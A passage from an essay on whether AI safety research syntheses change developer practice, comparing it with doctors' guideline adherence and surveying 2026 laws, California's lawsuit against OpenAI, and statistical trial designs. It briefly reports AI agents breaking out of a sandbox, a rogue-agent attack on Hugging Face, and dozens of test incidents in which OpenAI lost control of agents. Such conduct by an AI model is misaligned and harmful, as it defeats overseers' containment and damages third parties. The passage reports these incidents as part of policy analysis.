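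AI safety guidance also goes out of date much faster than clinical guidance. Advice on diabetic foot checks can stay correct for a decade. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 drew on evidence published before December 2025. It rated sandboxes as effective, and five months later OpenAI's agents broke out of one. The general advice to isolate agents was still right, but a company needed to know how strong the isolation had to be against a model that could find new vulnerabilities. Clinicians' adherence to guidance usually takes years to build up. A synthesis of AI safety research may be out of date sooner than that, although principles such as using several independent safeguards should last longer than technical details.

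Adherence is also harder to measure for AI developers than for clinicians. A health service can count foot checks, but AI developers' frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set their thresholds and how often they test. Bengio and colleagues found no standardized external audits of whether companies comply with their frameworks. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as several did in 2025. Without an agreed measure, nobody can give companies the kind of feedback that works moderately well on doctors.

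Finally, doctors have a duty to each patient and can lose their licence for neglecting it. Engineers generally need no licence to train an AI model, and most of the people a model could harm aren't the company's customers. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators wanted to create a duty of care for AI firms, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a duty would fall on the firm, not on individual engineers. This difference between doctors and engineers is easy to exaggerate, though, because doctors missed a large share of recommended care despite their professional duty.

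The second premise seems about right for advice that is costly to follow or slows a release. Companies' reasons for ignoring such advice differ from doctors', but are probably at least as strong. The analogy is weaker for cheap precautions, techniques that improve the product, and small developers who don't know the research. A synthesis might do better than 4 points in those cases.

### What levers exist in late 2026

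How much this matters in practice depends on whether syntheses lack other levers, and in 2026 they increasingly have some. The table pairs each medical lever with its nearest equivalent in AI safety.

| Lever on doctors | Nearest lever on AI developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule on how to treat | EU AI Act, with a code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| A duty to write and follow a protocol | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
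| The same | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Outside audit | Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2028 |
| Malpractice suits | California's suit against OpenAI | Began in November 2026 |
| Payment for good care | Contract terms and insurance premiums | Up to each buyer and insurer |
| Reminders and defaults | Checks in release software and agents' instructions | Up to each company |

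The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act sets binding requirements for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet them. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

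The Commission has only begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

American states have mostly required companies to disclose what they do. California's SB 53 makes large developers write, publish and comply with their own safety framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares SB 53 with New York's law. Both laws impose their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident and caps penalties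 at $1 million per violation. New York will give them 72 hours and allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's original law also required an annual independent audit and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed both provisions before the law took effect.

Illinois kept the audit in its law, which will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

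These state laws may not last, since the White House has urged Congress to override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do so for three years. The Senate draft with the duty of care would also override state AI laws, but it would be stronger than them in one respect, because it would let the federal government block unsafe models.

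SB 53 also had a gap. It didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have been trying to repair its reputation. The request also makes commercial sense, since a company that has to spend more on precautions anyway is better off if its competitors must do the same, which a law can require and a synthesis can't.

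### Disclosure with and without a subpoena

The attack also allows a rough comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure. California's attorney general announced an investigation in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, OpenAI had told the public about at most a third of them. The court hasn't tested the claim, and the two figures may use different definitions of an incident.

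OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports about it since the attack. Both claims could be true, but a company can disclose more than any law requires and still leave out most incidents.

European regulators also depended on voluntary disclosure. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

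Buyers and insurers could ask for the same information without waiting for legislation. A hospital could refuse to buy an AI system unless the developer followed a named set of practices, and an insurer could charge less to a developer that did. Insurers usually set premiums using records of past losses, but few such records exist for rare and severe AI failures, so an insurer would have to rely more on expert judgement about which practices reduce risk. A buyer's influence depends on having other suppliers to choose from, and only a few developers supply the most capable models.

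### How a synthesis can matter through a law

Governments, auditors and courts need to know what good practice is, and they can learn this from a synthesis even if no developer changes anything after reading it. California is the clearest example. After Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he convened a group of experts to advise on a better approach. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report drew on empirical research, historical cases and simulations, and proposed a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies manage their own risks but have to show how they do it.

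On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that he had rewritten SB 53 using the group's recommendations. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Newsom signed it on 29 September, little more than three months after the experts published their report. The law took effect in January and applied to all large developers, whether or not they had read the report or agreed with it. These developers were in the same position as the pediatricians whose managed care plans had decided on the hepatitis B vaccine for them.

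The governor had asked for the report, however, so this wasn't passive dissemination. The legislature also didn't need persuading that some law was necessary, because it had already passed a tougher bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) describes the new law as a pared-down successor to the bill Newsom vetoed. The experts may have made a law possible, or helped a reluctant governor settle for a weaker one. Either way, their report influenced what the law required, and Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

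A synthesis can also fill in the details of a law that is already in force. Illinois will require each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. A company that ignores a respected synthesis may then have to explain why to an auditor. In Europe, the code of practice requires companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code leaves many of the details open, so the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) draws on a legal analysis and best practices from other safety-critical industries to produce a detailed checklist. Developers could have ignored the same checklist if they had received it in 2022, but a company that receives a request for information from the Commission has a good reason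 to read it.

Much of the International AI Safety Report's material on risk management describes what companies already do. If a law refers to best practice, and auditors use such descriptions to determine what that is, the companies will have set their own standard. Companies below the average might improve, but the leaders would have no reason to. To avoid this, a synthesis has to state what companies should do as well as what they do now. The International AI Safety Report deliberately avoids making such recommendations.

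AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the lighter approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so mandatory transparency is the right starting point. The choice depends on whether customers, insurers and prosecutors act on what companies disclose. If they do, disclosure may be enough.

### How a synthesis can matter in court

Xinhua reports that California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Neither is specific to AI. The state wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, that would total only $400,000, so the orders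 and the loss of profits probably matter more to OpenAI.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Published research can help prove such a claim. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A synthesis could do the same in another case. OpenAI reviewed the International AI Safety Report before publication, so it would struggle to argue that it didn't know about the risks described there.

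The state also claims that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, voluntary safety frameworks will carry more legal risk than they seemed to when companies began publishing them, because a prosecutor can compare a company's promises with what it did. Companies could respond by keeping their promises, by promising less, or by publishing less research that a prosecutor could quote. The last two would leave less material for the next synthesis. Laws that require disclosure reduce this problem, because companies can't comply by staying silent.

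None of this is settled, and the case is less than a month old. Bengio and colleagues noted in February that liability for AI harms was still unclear, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and several companies may share responsibility for one product.

### Why ten companies can't reveal a 4-point effect

A direct test would be better than an analogy. Suppose researchers send a synthesis to five of ten frontier developers and later examine 1,000 decisions at each company, such as whether a team tested a safeguard before a release. If adherence is near 50% and each group has the same number of decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about

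$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{km}}$$

on each side of the estimate. Here $k$ is the number of companies or teams, $m$ the number of decisions examined in each, and $\rho$ the intracluster correlation. The table compares the ten companies with 400 smaller units. Both designs examine 10,000 decisions.

| Design | Interval if $\rho$ is 0.05 | Interval if $\rho$ is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 companies, 1,000 decisions each | ±14.0 points | ±34.0 points |
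| 400 teams or small developers, 25 decisions each | ±2.9 points | ±5.6 points |

With ten companies and the lower correlation, a true gain of 4 points would produce a statistically significant result less than one time in ten. Examining more decisions wouldn't help, because the interval can't shrink below ±13.9 points. Even with the lower correlation, a trial of ten companies could detect only an effect of more than 20 points, and the higher correlation is more realistic for whole companies, since one policy often governs thousands of decisions. With 400 units and the lower correlation, the trial would detect a 4-point gain about three times in four.

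Researchers could recruit the 400 units from teams inside large companies or from small developers. Randomly assigning teams within each large company would test the people who matter most, and differences between companies would affect both groups equally. But teams talk to each other, as the doctors at Lawndale did, and if the control teams picked up half of the benefit, a 4-point gain would look like a 2-point gain. Small developers would have less contact with each other, and more of them would find the advice new. But a positive result with them might not carry over to a frontier developer, which has its own safety researchers and more to lose from a delay.

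The trial would need a synthesis that recommends specific actions, and someone would have to check company records for those actions without knowing which group each team was in. Asking developers what they do would not be enough, because doctors and programmers overstate their adherence so much. Hibbert's team could turn only a small share of clinical recommendations into usable indicators, and the researchers should expect the same of a synthesis.

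Once a synthesis is public, the control group can read it too, as the control doctors in Ontario could. The researchers could avoid this by giving a random half of the participants a confidential draft and publishing it three months later. A third group could receive the draft along with a lever, such as a release checklist that a named manager has to sign. The comparison between the two groups that receive the draft may be the more useful one, because the lever should have a larger effect, which is easier to detect.

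For frontier developers, a record of individual decisions would be more informative than an average. Before the synthesis is published, each company could confidentially report which of the recommended practices it already follows. An outside evaluator could check again a year later and ask, for each change, who proposed it, what evidence they cited, and whether a regulator or customer had asked for it. Companies might credit the synthesis to flatter its authors, or deny that a lawsuit had influenced them, so the evaluator would need to see internal documents from the time of the decision.
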